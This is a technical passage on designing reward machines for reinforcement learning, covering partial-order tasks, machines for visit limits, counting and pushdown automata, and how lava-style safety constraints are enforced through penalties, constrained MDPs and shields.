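The Minecraft tasks originally came with sketches, which are fixed sequences of subgoals. A sketch for the bridge has to list either iron or wood first, although the task allows either order. Toro Icarte and colleagues removed these unnecessary orderings when they wrote the tasks as reward machines, so an agent can start with whichever material is closer.

Requiring an unnecessary order can make a task longer. In the corridor, the quickest success takes nine moves when the order is fixed as A, B, door. If the keys may come in either order, the agent can fetch key B first, then key A, and step onto the door from cell 1, which takes seven moves. With γ = 0.9, the return from the start rises from about 0.43 to 0.53. An agent that learns perfectly from the fixed-order machine would never find the shorter route, because the machine gives no reward for it.

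Planning researchers call a plan that leaves some of the order open a partial-order plan. *Symbolic Plans as High-Level Instructions for Reinforcement Learning* (Illanes, Yan and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a set of actions with rules about which must come before which. It represents one sequential plan for each full ordering that obeys the rules. The bridge plan represents two, because the agent can get iron and wood in either order before going to the factory.

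Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024), in *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines*, let the machine accept every partial-order plan for a goal. In their version of the bridge task, the agent can build an iron bridge from wood and iron at the factory, or a rope bridge from wood and grass at the toolshed. They prove that, from every starting state, the best policy for a machine with all the plans does at least as well as the best policy for a machine with one partial-order plan. The best policy for that one plan also does at least as well as the best policy for any single sequence the plan allows. This holds because the more permissive machine accepts every way of finishing the task that the stricter one accepts.

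The theorem is about the best possible policies, which agents may not find in limited time, so Varricchione and colleagues trained agents on three tasks. They used ten maps of 41 by 41 cells for each task and trained each agent for ten million steps. In all three tasks, agents with the most permissive machine earned the highest rewards, followed by those with a single partial-order plan and then those with a single sequence. In one example, the agent had to get either gold or a gem. The permissive agent chose the gem and finished in 60 steps. An agent whose machine required getting gold by a rope bridge took 63 steps, and one restricted to an iron bridge had still not learned to finish.

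The permissive agents also learned more slowly, most clearly in the gold-or-gem task. Some of this slowdown may be avoidable, because the states of Varricchione and colleagues' machine are sequences of situations. The machine therefore has separate states for "wood, then iron" and "iron, then wood", even though the same steps remain after both. Their construction gives the bridge machine eight live states, when six, one for each set of materials, would be enough. Merging the duplicates would not remove all of the slowdown, since an agent with more ways to finish has more to explore.

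### Agenda and coupled reward machines

*Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) addresses the growth in the number of reward machine states when the parts of a task can be done in any order. In its main example, an agent on a grid has to bring a number of boxes to a station, carrying one at a time. The designer describes this task with a numeric reward machine, which reads a counter of uncollected boxes and needs only two live states for any number of boxes. An agent cannot learn well from this machine directly, because one state covers many stages of the task, so a program first expands it into an ordinary reward machine.

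The plain expansion contains duplicate states. With two boxes, it has seven live states, and in two of them the agent has delivered one box and is carrying the other to the station. These two differ only in the order in which the agent collected the boxes.

An agenda reward machine removes duplicate states by merging those with the same label. Each label consists of the state's distance from the initial state, its agenda (the set of unordered subtasks still to be done), and its current objective. In a task such as "a, then b, then a again", where the agenda is always empty, the distance distinguishes the two states whose objective is a.

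With two boxes, merging only reduces the live states from seven to six. With eight boxes, it would reduce them from 178,881 to 510, if every order has its own branch before merging, as in the two-box case. The saving is large only because the unmerged design is wasteful. A designer who let each state be a set of finished subtasks would also arrive at 510, and this number still roughly doubles with each extra box.

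Coupled reward machines deal with the remaining growth by splitting states. Where the agent may choose between box 1 and box 2, the machine has two coupled states, one with box 1 as its objective and one with box 2, and the agent counts as being in both at once. This makes the machine larger again, with 1,279 live states for eight boxes. But every state now has a single objective, and all states with the same objective can share one policy, so eight boxes and a station require nine policies. On a grid of 10 by 10 cells with four moves, the agent has to learn 3,600 action values, compared with 204,000 with separate values for each of the 510 agenda states.

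The agent also has to choose an order. For each coupled state, it stores the fewest steps it has ever taken to finish the task from there, and it heads for the objective with the lowest number. In the two-box example, the numbers are 12 for starting with box 1 and 10 for starting with box 2, so the agent fetches box 2 first. Occasionally it picks an objective at random, favoring transitions it hasn't tried. The table of step counts still grows exponentially with the number of boxes, but it has one entry per machine state, whereas ordinary Q-learning stores a value for every combination of machine state, cell and action.

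Levina and colleagues compared their method with ordinary Q-learning on pairs of environment state and machine state. They also compared it with a faster variant that uses counterfactual experience, replaying each real step as if the machine had been in its other states. They ran every method with ten random seeds, for up to a million steps or 40 hours.

- In the delivery task, with two to eight boxes, the coupled method learned fastest. Counterfactual learning came next, and it was faster with agenda machines than with the unmerged ones. The unmerged machines ran out of memory with more than five boxes.
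- In an office grid, the agent had to bring coffee to between two and six offices without stepping on a decoration. The coupled method again learned fastest, but merging made little difference to the speed of counterfactual learning.
- In the water world, the agent had to touch between two and five balls of given colours in any order without touching any others. Here a neural network estimated the action values, and the coupled method was again the fastest.

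The delivery and office results differ because a box disappears from the grid once the agent collects it, while an office stays in place. After the agent has taken box 1, walking over its cell no longer produces the event, so replaying that step for a machine state in which box 1 is still uncollected would teach the agent something false. The program must skip these states, and the agenda labels help it identify the states where a replay is still valid.

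Splitting a task into separate objectives can also worsen the overall result. In the water world, an agent that reaches one ball as fast as possible may be moving too quickly to turn towards the next. Levina and colleagues therefore make the reward for finishing a subtask depend on the length of the whole episode. If every ordinary step has the same reward, finishing a subtask is worth 1 in an episode that equals the shortest so far, and γ^(d+1) in an episode that is d steps longer, down to a fixed minimum. With a constant reward of 1 instead, the water-world agents settled on worse policies. The grid experiments all used the constant reward, because the path to one box does not affect how the agent can move afterwards.

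Levina and colleagues state that their method converges to an optimal solution in deterministic environments. The guarantee does not extend to neural networks, and the method's use of step counts suggests two further limits. In an environment with random outcomes, the smallest number of steps ever seen may come from one lucky run, so it does not reliably show which order is best on average. The counts also depend only on the machine state, not on the agent's cell. This did not matter in the delivery tests because the agent always started in the same cell. With random starts, the agent would favour the same first box wherever it started, while an agent that learns on pairs of cell and machine state can choose the nearer one.

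Sharing one policy per objective has a drawback when the best way to reach a goal changes during the task. For the task "a, then b, then a again", it may be best to arrive slowly on the first visit to a and at full speed on the second. A shared policy cannot do both unless the environment state includes which visit it is.

A richer language for the machine's conditions can also keep it small. *FORM* (Ardon, Parac and colleagues, 2025) labels transitions with first-order logic, which can refer to all objects of a kind or to at least one of them. Its example task is to visit all yellow checkpoints, then any blue checkpoint, and then the goal. With two yellow checkpoints, an ordinary machine needs five live states. Three of these are for the yellow stage, when the agent has visited neither yellow checkpoint, only the first, or only the second. A first-order machine needs three live states, one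 each for the yellow, blue and goal stages, however many checkpoints there are.

A first-order machine still has to track which checkpoints the agent has visited, so it stores every observation since it entered its current state in a buffer. It moves on once the buffer includes all the yellow checkpoints. With n of them, there are 2ⁿ − 1 different sets that the agent may have visited before the stage is complete. If the agent knows only its position and the machine state, it cannot tell which checkpoints are left, so the best next move may depend on something it doesn't observe. The compact machine is easier to write and to reuse on a map with a different number of checkpoints, but the number of possible situations still grows exponentially with n.

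## Writing a machine for limits on visits, such as never entering a cell twice

The machines for ordered keys only have to record which keys the agent has collected. The rule "never enter a cell twice" takes far more memory, because it can forbid any cell that the agent has already entered. Suppose the environment has N cells and the labelling function gives one event at each step, naming the cell the agent is in after the step. The machine state can then be the visited set V, the set of cells the agent has entered so far. It begins empty, and a dummy first step adds the starting cell. What happens when the machine reads cell c depends on V:

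- If c is not in V, the next state is V with c added, and the reward is 0.
- If c is in V, the next state is failure, and the reward is −1.

In the corridor, an agent walks from cell 3 to cell 2, then to cell 1, then back to cell 2. The machine passes through the states {3}, {2, 3} and {1, 2, 3}, then enters the failure state. With these events, bumping into a wall also breaks the rule, because the agent ends the step in a cell it has already entered.

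### The smallest automaton for the rule

N cells have 2ᴺ subsets, so the machine has 2ᴺ + 1 states, counting failure. No automaton that applies the rule correctly to every sequence of cells can have fewer. Of any two different visited sets, one contains a cell c that the other lacks. If c comes next, it breaks the rule after one history but not after the other, so by the Myhill–Nerode theorem the two histories need different states. All 2ᴺ sets occur, because a sequence can list the cells of any set. Failure needs its own state because the agent has already broken the rule there and in no other state.

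A similar argument works for a limit of k visits per cell. The machine stores a count from 0 to k for each cell, which gives (k + 1)ᴺ combinations, plus a failure state. Suppose one history contains a visits to some cell c and another contains b, where a < b. If the agent then enters c another k + 1 − b times in each case, the second history exceeds the limit, while the first still has at most k visits. So each combination needs its own state.

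| Environment | N | At most 1 visit | At most 2 visits | At most 3 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 by 2 grid | 4 | 17 | 82 | 257 |
| Corridor | 5 | 33 | 244 | 1,025 |
| 4 by 4 grid | 16 | 65,537 | 43,046,722 | about 4.3 billion |
| 5 by 5 grid | 25 | 33,554,433 | about 847 billion | about 1.1 quadrillion |

A program can store the visited set as 25 bits and work out the next state when it needs it, so a designer doesn't have to write out 33 million states. The number of states is a bigger problem for learning. With four moves, Q-learning on pairs of cell and visited set would have a table of about 3.4 billion values for the 5 by 5 grid.

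### Which visited sets can occur

The proof covers every sequence of cells, but an agent on a grid can only move to a neighbouring cell. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that a machine only has to give the correct rewards for sequences that the environment can produce.

Take a 2 by 2 grid with cells a and b in the top row and c and d below them. The agent starts in a. It can be in the following situations without having broken the rule.

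| Moves made | Cell and visited set |
|---|---|
| 0 | a with {a} |
| 1 | b with {a, b}, or c with {a, c} |
| 2 | d with {a, b, d}, or d with {a, c, d} |
| 3 | c with {a, b, c, d}, or b with {a, b, c, d} |

That makes 7 live pairs of cell and visited set, compared with 4 × 16 = 64 in the full product. The visited set must contain both the starting cell and the current one, and the agent can be in the starting cell only before its first move. These conditions leave 13 pairs, and the layout of the grid rules out 6 more. For example, the agent cannot be in d having visited only a and d.

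Two live states are enough for this grid if the events describe whole steps and not just the cell reached. The machine is in the first state at the start, after the first move, and in d if the agent came through b. It is in the second state in d if the agent came through c, and in the last cell on either route. One live state is too few because the step from d to c breaks the rule only if the agent came through c.

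In the corridor, the rule needs no memory. An agent that starts in cell 3 can obey it only by continuing in the direction of its first move, so each cell has one live visited set. A step away from cell 3 is always safe, and any other step breaks the rule, so the reward is Markov and one live state is enough.

In a 4 by 4 grid with a fixed start, the visited set must again contain the starting cell and the current one, and the agent cannot return to the start. These constraints reduce the number of pairs of current cell and visited set from 1,048,576 to 245,761. The grid's layout rules out some of the remaining pairs, but finding them requires searching the possible walks, which are much more numerous than in a smaller grid.

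### How the rule changes a task

Every move that obeys the rule enters a new cell, and there are only N − 1 cells besides the start, so the agent must break the rule by its Nth move unless the episode ends first. If the task has no goal and no step limit, the agent can only delay the penalty. On the 2 by 2 grid with γ = 0.9, it can make three safe moves and fail on the fourth, for a return of −γ³, or about −0.73, compared with −1 for failing on the first.

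In a task with a single goal, the rule against entering a cell twice often makes no difference. A shortest path never revisits a cell, because removing the loop would shorten it. If moves are deterministic and the only reward is for reaching the goal, an agent with γ below 1 already prefers a shortest path. The visited set then adds a lot of memory without improving the best policy. The rule can matter if the agent sometimes slips into a neighbouring cell, because a slip may take it back to a cell it has left.

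The rule makes the ordered-key task impossible in the corridor, because after fetching key A the agent has to walk back through cells 2 and 3 to reach key B. A limit of two visits per cell is still too strict, because the agent is in cell 3 at the start, again on its way to key B, and a third time on its way to the door. A limit of three allows the nine-move walk.

An agent that must visit every cell without entering any of them twice has to find a Hamiltonian path, a route through a graph that visits each point exactly once. On a full rectangular grid, an agent that starts in a corner can sweep back and forth row by row. For maps in general, deciding whether such a path exists is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Nobody has found such an algorithm or proved that none exists.

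The size of the automaton does not determine how long this search must take, because a planner doesn't have to build the automaton. Researchers often argued that such problems need exponential time by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The theory blog Computational Complexity (2026) covered the refutation of that hypothesis in October. The bound of 2ᴺ + 1 states comes from comparing histories and does not depend on the hypothesis.

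Simple planning rules can also fail when the agent may not revisit cells. *Multi-agent Multi-target Path Planning in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) describes a computationally light method for visiting a set of targets: the agent always heads for the unvisited target it can reach in the least expected time. If revisits are allowed, a bad choice only makes the route longer. Suppose they are not, and the agent starts in the middle of the top row of a grid with two rows and three columns. All three neighbours are one step away, so the method may choose the cell below. Two unvisited cells then remain on each side, and the agent can reach only one side. It could have visited every cell by moving left or right first.

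### Capped and unlimited counts

The machines above need only finitely many states to count visits up to a limit k, because every count above k has the same consequence. Toro Icarte and colleagues write that a reward machine cannot express how many times the agent has reached a state, and Bester, Rosman and colleagues (2023) write in *Counting Reward Automata* that current methods cannot solve any problem that involves such counting. Both statements hold only for unlimited counts.

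An unlimited count needs infinitely many states. Suppose the agent should visit A any number of times and then visit B equally often. Exactly i visits to B complete the task after i visits to A, but not after any other number of visits to A, so each value of i needs its own state. Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, also state that a reward machine exists for this task when the number of visits is fixed, but that no single machine works for every number.

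If episodes last at most H steps, no visit count can exceed H + 1, even including the starting cell, so a finite machine is always enough. In practice, the question is usually how large the machine has to be.

### Cheaper rules

A designer can save most of the memory by applying the rule to a few marked cells. With m marked cells, the machine needs 2ᵐ live states, so three marked cells in the 5 by 5 grid need 8. This suits a task where only certain cells matter, such as one with a weak bridge that can bear a single crossing. The rule doesn't limit visits to the other 22 cells, so the agent can walk in circles there indefinitely.

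Another option is to forbid only immediate backtracking, or returning to the cell the agent has just left. If the events give the direction of each successful move, the machine only needs to record the last direction. That takes five live states on a grid of any size, one for each direction and one for the start. The agent can still circle a block of four cells forever. It cannot turn around in a dead end, so the ordered-key task remains impossible in the corridor.

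A soft limit, which holds only on average, does not require storing counts. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses one to limit visits to groups of state–action pairs, because storing the counts would make the state space exponentially large. The method adds an end state that the agent enters after the permitted number of visits on average. For example, if each visit to a cell ends the run with probability 1/3, the run lasts three visits on average. But a third of runs end on the first visit, and about 30% continue past the third. A soft limit therefore cannot replace a strict one when a single extra visit would do harm.

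If the full rule is necessary, the designer can give a neural network the visited set as N bits, alongside the agent's cell. For the 5 by 5 grid, that means 25 extra inputs instead of a table with billions of entries. The network can apply what it learns from one set to similar ones, but its estimates may be wrong for the many sets that did not appear in training. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that tabular Q-learning converges to an optimal policy if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, but that a deep Q-network has no such guarantee.

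### Counting reward automata

A counting reward automaton is a reward machine with a fixed number of counters, each holding a non-negative whole number. On each transition, the automaton can add a constant to a counter or subtract a constant from it. Its next state and reward depend on its current state, the events, and whether each counter is zero. It cannot directly test for any other value. It can also make transitions without reading an event.

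Bester and colleagues illustrate this with a grid of letters. The agent must keep visiting the letter A until a B replaces it, which happens after N visits, then visit B, and then visit C exactly N times. The automaton has two live states, u₀ for counting up and u₁ for counting down. The table shows a successful run with N = 2.

| Event | Automaton state afterwards | Counter afterwards |
|---|---|---|
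| A | u₀ | 1 |
| A | u₀ | 2 |
| B | u₁ | 2 |
| C | u₁ | 1 |
| C | u₁ | 0 |
| none needed | success, with a reward of 1 | 0 |

An ordinary reward machine can handle this task only up to a fixed maximum value of N. If that maximum is 10, the machine needs 21 live states: 11 for the number of visits to A so far, from 0 to 10, and 10 for the number of visits to C still to come.

The automaton is smaller, but the agent has just as much to learn, because the best action still depends on the counter. Bester and colleagues therefore train agents on combinations of environment state, automaton state and counter values. They limit episode length to keep the number of combinations finite. If episodes last at most 100 steps and each counter rises by at most 1 per step, one counter multiplies the number of pairs of environment and automaton state by 101, and two counters multiply it by 10,201.

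The same applies to the no-revisit rule. If each cell has its own counter, a counting automaton needs only one live state, because a nonzero counter means that the agent has already entered the cell. But the N counters can be zero or nonzero in 2ᴺ combinations, one for each set of visited cells.

Bester and colleagues tested their method on a longer letter task, in which the agent visits A N times, then B, then C, and then D N times. Over 40 trials, agents with the counting automaton needed fewer steps to learn the task than agents with ordinary reward machines. But each ordinary machine covered only one value of N, so those agents had to learn a separate policy for every value. A single ordinary machine covering all values up to a limit would have been a fairer comparison, since its states can hold the same information as the automaton and its counter.

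In an office task, the agent had to collect a random amount of mail, make one coffee for each item and deliver everything. The automaton needed three live states and two counters regardless of the amount of mail, while the ordinary machine grew with the maximum amount. Agents again learned faster with the automaton. When they had to deliver only a single item of mail, which requires no counting, they performed about equally well with either machine.

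Donnelly and colleagues go further by letting the machine store numbers in variables and compare them with other values. They write the machines in the Runtime Monitoring Language (RML), which is designed for checking sequences of events. In one experiment, the letter A showed a number from 1 to 10, and the agent then had to visit B once, C once, and D that many times. Agents with RML machines learned the task for every number.

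Agents with counting automata failed for numbers above 3 only because Donnelly and colleagues had given those automata events for just the numbers 1 to 3. For numbers 1 to 3, agents learned faster with a counting automaton and counterfactual experience than with the RML machine. RML machines can have infinitely many states, and the convergence guarantee for tabular Q-learning then no longer applies. The experiments avoided this by using tasks with finitely many states.

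Donnelly and colleagues also argue that counting automata handle thresholds badly. In their example, an agent that reaches B should then visit C if it has seen A fewer than M times, and D otherwise. They conclude that a counting automaton needs about M states or M counters, because it can test a counter only for zero. But one counter is enough under Bester and colleagues' definition. The automaton can add M to the counter at the start and subtract 1 for each A until the counter reaches zero. If the counter is nonzero when the agent reaches B, the agent has seen A fewer than M times.

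### Pushdown reward machines

Some tasks depend on the order of past events as well as their number. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack to the reward machine. A stack is a list in which the machine can read and remove only the top symbol, the one it added most recently.

In one maze task, the agent must find a treasure and then retrace its path to the start. On the way out, the machine adds the direction of each move to its stack. Once the agent has found the treasure, each move must reverse the direction at the top of the stack, which the machine then removes. Suppose the agent reaches the treasure by moving right, right and up. The top symbol is "up", so the agent must first go down. The remaining two symbols are both "right", so it must then go left twice. It receives a reward of 1 for arriving back at the start,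 while a wrong move on the way back gives a reward of −1 and ends the task.

A pushdown machine can express any task that a counting automaton with one counter can, because its stack height can serve as the counter. It can also express some tasks that one counter cannot. An automaton with two counters is more powerful than a pushdown machine, since it can carry out any computation. A stack is little help with the no-revisit rule, because the machine cannot search below the top symbol for a cell the agent has visited.

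The stack can make the product very large. With four directions, the machine may have any of 1,398,101 different stacks after up to ten outward moves. Varricchione and colleagues therefore also train agents that see only the top few symbols. An agent that sees one symbol distinguishes only five cases: the four directions and an empty stack. In the maze, this agent can do just as well as one that sees the whole stack, because the top symbol determines the correct move on the way back.

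Varricchione and colleagues give a test for when a partial view of the stack is enough. If any two situations that look the same to the agent have equal values and the same best actions, the agent can do as well as one that sees the whole stack. The test is stricter than necessary, because situations that look the same only need to have a best action in common. In the maze, two stacks with the same top symbol can have different heights, so the agent is further from its reward with one than with the other. Their values then differ, although the best move is the same.

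Varricchione and colleagues tested agents in mazes of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 cells, with a limit on the running time of each episode. With ordinary Q-learning, agents that saw only the top symbol of the stack learned the task in all three mazes. Agents that saw the whole stack learned it only in the smallest maze, as did agents with a counting automaton. To record a path, the automaton had to encode it as one large number and build that number up in small constant steps, which took exponentially long. Counterfactual experience did not help in the larger mazes, because replaying each step for every stack seen so far used up the time.

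In a letter task like Bester and colleagues' example, each visit to A turned it into B with probability 1/2, so the number of visits to A had no fixed maximum. With a pushdown machine, agents that saw only the top symbol of the stack learned about as fast using ordinary Q-learning as agents with a counting automaton and counterfactual experience. Agents that saw the whole stack learned much more slowly unless they also used counterfactual experience.

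An agent that sees only the top symbol can earn less reward when it needs to plan ahead. In an appendix to the preprint of the same paper, Varricchione and colleagues describe a task in which the stack lists between one and five paint stains, and the agent requests soap to clean them. A request for i units carries a penalty of i/(i + 1), so requesting three units at once has a penalty of 0.75, while three requests for one unit have a total penalty of 1.5. An agent that sees only the top symbol knows that there is at least one stain, but not how many. In the experiment, agents that could see more symbols earned more reward, and only the agent that saw all five requested the right amount every time.

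## Writing a machine for safety constraints, such as never touching lava

A ban on touching lava needs far less memory than a ban on revisiting cells, because the machine only has to record whether the agent has ever touched lava. For example, the machine for the task "visit A and B in any order, and never touch lava" has three events (A, B and lava) and three live states, for having visited neither place, only A, or only B.

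| Visited so far | Events at this step | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | lava | failure | 0 |
| neither | A and B, no lava | success | 1 |
| neither | A only | A | 0 |
| neither | B only | B | 0 |
| neither | none of the three | neither | 0 |
| A | lava | failure | 0 |
| A | B and no lava | success | 1 |
| A | neither B nor lava | A | 0 |
| B | lava | failure | 0 |
| B | A and no lava | success | 1 |
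| B | neither A nor lava | B | 0 |

Suppose the corridor has a sixth cell, to the right of key B, that contains lava. The walk from cell 3 through cells 2, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 succeeds on move 6. An agent that instead goes right first and walks through cells 4 and 5 into cell 6 fails on move 3.

Lava takes priority over the other events in every state, so an agent cannot succeed by touching lava and reaching its last target in the same step. Alechina and Logan's machine for delivering coffee and mail lacks this priority in its last stage, as does the 2018 office machine.

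Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2026) use a very similar task in *DeepDFA*, in which a robot must visit a pickaxe and a gem in any order and then go to a door, without ever touching lava. The door adds a fourth live state, for having visited both items. Umili and colleagues assume that exactly one of five symbols (pickaxe, gem, door, lava or empty cell) is true at each step, so each live state needs only five transitions.

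### Combining a task machine with a safety machine

A designer can also build the lava machine from two simpler ones. The task machine tracks only visits to A and B, and has four states: neither visited, only A, only B, and both. The safety machine tracks only lava, and has two states: "clean" until the agent touches lava, and "touched" from then on. Running the two side by side gives 4 × 2 = 8 pairs of states, and the combined machine gives a reward of 1 if the task machine finishes while the safety machine is still clean.

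The agent can never earn any reward from the four pairs that contain "touched", so the designer can merge them into a single failure state. The pair of "both" and "clean" is the success state, and the other three pairs are the live states. This reduces the machine from eight states to five.

In temporal logic, the designer joins the two parts with "and":

G ¬lava ∧ F A ∧ F B.

Alechina and Logan write their office task in this form and convert it into a reward machine that gives a reward of 1 for success and −∞ for a violation.

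An agent that has visited A and B without touching lava satisfies the formula at that moment, but would violate it by touching lava on the next step. If the machine treats success as terminal, it stops enforcing the ban on lava at that point. If a robot also has to get home safely, its task must include the journey home. Alechina and Logan's formula avoids the problem by requiring the agent to stay stopped once it has reached the office.

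A ban on a single event adds a failure state to the task machine but no live states. Further bans of this kind can share the same failure state. A constraint that needs its own memory makes the machine larger, because its live states multiply with those of the task. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) study regular safety properties. Every violation of such a property shows up after finitely many steps, and a finite automaton can recognise the sequences that violate it. In one of their examples, from the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine that picks up a diver must return to the surface within 30 steps. The automaton has to count the steps, so it needs about 30 live states. Combined with a task that has three live states, it could need about 90.

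### What should happen when the agent touches lava

The designer can end the episode at the first contact with lava, let it continue in the failure state, or apply a penalty and let the task go on. Suppose an agent in the extended corridor walks through cells 4, 5, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, so it touches lava on move 3 and reaches its second key on move 8. The table gives its return from the start when γ is 0.9.

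| At contact | Return |
|---|---|
| End the episode | 0 |
| Continue in the failure state | 0 |
| Charge 1 and end the episode | −0.81 |
| Charge 1 and let the task go on | −0.33 |

The first two rows agree for every walk. Toro Icarte and colleagues define the reward as zero once the machine has reached a terminal state, so a policy earns the same return whether or not the episode stops there. Ending the episode saves training steps, but a physical robot would still be in the lava, and someone would have to decide what it does next.

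In a failure state without further rewards, every action is worth 0, so nothing discourages a second contact. This is harmless if the first contact destroys the robot, but in an office full of decorations, an agent that has broken one has no reason to avoid breaking the others. The designer can fix this by making failure a non-terminal state that gives a negative reward for each further contact.

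If the task continues after a penalty, the machine doesn't need a failure state, and the lava reward is Markov. This suits damage that the designer is willing to trade against speed, but it no longer enforces a ban, because the agent can benefit from touching lava when the time saved outweighs the penalty.

Ending the episode when the agent touches lava can also encourage it to fail if ordinary steps have negative rewards. Suppose each step gives a reward of −0.2, success adds 1 and takes ten steps, and lava is two steps away. With γ = 0.9, finishing the task has a return of about −0.92, while walking into the lava has a return of −0.38, so the agent does better by failing quickly. Reward shaping, which adds rewards for progress to speed up learning, can also unintentionally reward the agent for entering the failure state.

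### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose an agent can choose between two routes to its goal, where success pays 1. The risky route takes four steps, and on the second step the agent touches lava with probability 0.1, which ends the episode. The safe detour takes ten steps. If contact costs c, the expected returns from the start are

risky route: 0.9γ³ − 0.1γc

safe detour: γ⁹.

With γ = 0.9 and no penalty, the risky route is worth 0.656 and the detour 0.387, so the agent takes the risky route. It prefers the detour only if the penalty c is greater than (0.656 − 0.387) / 0.09, or about 2.99. With γ = 0.99, the risky route is worth 0.873 and the detour 0.914, so the agent takes the detour even without a penalty. The agent's choice switches at γ ≈ 0.983. A designer who chooses γ only to speed up learning therefore also affects how much danger the agent accepts.

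The necessary penalty also grows as contact becomes less likely. In the next table, γ stays at 0.9 and only the probability of contact on the second step changes.

| Probability of contact | Risky route without a penalty | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.656 | 2.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.722 | 37.1 |
| 0.001 | 0.728 | 379 |

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an agent may still choose a collision with a penalty of 100 if it expects more reward elsewhere. The last row shows a case where 100 is too small. No finite penalty deters every risk, because the gamble is worthwhile whenever the probability of incurring the penalty is small enough.

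A very large penalty causes the opposite problem when no route is completely safe. Suppose the penalty for contact is 40 and the detour also has a 2% chance of contact on its second step. The detour is then worth about −0.34, and the agent does better by never setting out.

Alechina and Logan take this to the extreme with a penalty of −∞. They state that an optimal policy for such a machine is guaranteed to satisfy the task's formula if that is possible. An infinite penalty rules out the risky route in the example, which a reward of 0 for failure would not. But if every route carries some risk, then every attempt is worth −∞, however small the risk. The infinite penalty also causes trouble in Q-learning, which moves its estimate part of the way towards each new result. After one contact the estimate is −∞, and no later success can raise it.

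*ROSARL* (2023) tries to free the designer from choosing the penalty. The agent updates an estimate of the penalty it needs during training and uses that estimate as the reward whenever it reaches an unsafe state. One of the test environments is a small grid with lava.

Discounting also weakens the penalty for late contacts. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 3 for touching lava on step 50 lowers the return from the start by only 0.017. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore use a separate cost that applies no discount until the agent breaks the rule. From then on, the agent incurs a cost of 1 per step, discounted by γ. The total is 1/(1 − γ), whether the first contact is on step 2 or step 500. A policy that ever breaks the rule with probability p has an expected cost of p/(1 − γ), so minimising this cost minimises the probability of contact.

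Hahn and colleagues also show why safety alone is not a sufficient objective, using the example of a robot that travels back and forth between two laboratories. One door has a "zapper" that the robot must disable the first time it passes. Disabling it opens a shorter route, but if the robot fails, it can never complete its task. When failure is unlikely enough, a robot that maximises discounted reward tries the door, while one that maximises the probability of completing the task takes the longer route. But a robot that optimises only for its long-term duties can keep putting them off to avoid the penalties along the way.

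Hahn and colleagues combine the two objectives by letting the agent make promises about its entire future, such as visiting both laboratories again and again. If the agent breaks a promise, it receives the worst possible payoff, regardless of the rewards it has collected. It therefore maximises discounted reward only among strategies that keep its promises.

A restraining bolt also keeps safety rules separate from the original task, so a designer can add one without rewriting the agent's reward function. It is a module with its own sensors that monitors rules written in temporal logic and gives the agent extra rewards for obeying them. Because it works through rewards, the penalty calculation applies to it too.

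A reward machine can express the ban on lava without enforcing it. It determines the reward for each walk, but the agent can still choose a walk that might end in lava.

### Limiting the expected cost

A constrained MDP has a cost signal alongside the reward. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost stays within a budget. For the lava task, the cost can be 1 when the machine enters its failure state and 0 otherwise. The designer can then set the budget to an acceptable probability of touching lava, instead of working out a penalty that would produce that probability.

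However, the budget applies to the average. If it is 0.05 in the example with two routes, an agent that tosses a fair coin at the start to choose its route meets it exactly. With γ = 0.9, the agent's return is about 0.52, compared with 0.387 for always taking the detour, but it still accepts a 10% risk in half of its episodes. Goodall and Belardinelli consider constrained MDPs inappropriate for many highly safety-critical uses because they enforce safety only in expectation.

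*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) uses a stricter version with a separate limit for each step, so a low cost at one step cannot make up for a high cost at another. The learner may still exceed these limits while exploring, but the method controls the total excess.

*Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) distinguishes soft violation, in which episodes under budget offset those over it, from hard violation, which adds up only the excesses. For example, suppose the budget is 0.05 and the agent alternates between policies with expected costs of 0.1 and 0. After 1,000 episodes, its soft violation is 0, while its hard violation is 500 × 0.05 = 25. The paper's guarantees apply to these running totals, so individual episodes can still be unsafe during learning.

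### Blocking dangerous actions

A shield is a component that blocks actions it classifies as too dangerous. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a version for environments with random outcomes. In tests on the game Pac-Man and on service robots, shielded agents needed far fewer episodes to learn.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) defines the risk of an action as the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. The shield blocks every action whose risk is above a chosen limit. If no action is below the limit, it allows only the least risky ones.

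In the example with two routes, the second step of the risky route has a risk of 0.1, so a shield with a limit of 0.05 blocks it for every γ and every reward. The shield still allows the first step if the agent can then turn back safely.

Pranger and Könighofer trained agents on a grid with slippery tiles next to lava. The agent slipped with probability 0.1 and received a reward of 1 at the goal and -1 in the lava. Agents with a shield, set to a limit of 0.01 or 0.001, touched lava only a few times and earned high rewards early in training. Agents without a shield also reached a reasonable reward, but they kept touching lava throughout training. Some of those contacts may have come from random exploration. A penalty cannot prevent these contacts, because the agent has to touch lava to learn about the penalty.

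Limiting the risk of each action does not by itself limit the total risk. An agent that takes an independent 1% risk of touching lava on each of 100 steps has about a 63% chance of touching it at least once. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that no shield can both guarantee a limit on the total risk and leave every sufficiently safe policy unchanged.

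The proof uses an example in which chance sends the agent to one of two places with equal probability. Each place offers a safe action and a fatal one, and the total risk must not exceed 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one place is within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always dies. The shield has information only about the place the agent reached, not about what the agent would have done in the other. To guarantee the limit, it must block the fatal action in at least one place. This interferes with a policy that takes the fatal action only there, even though that policy is within the limit.

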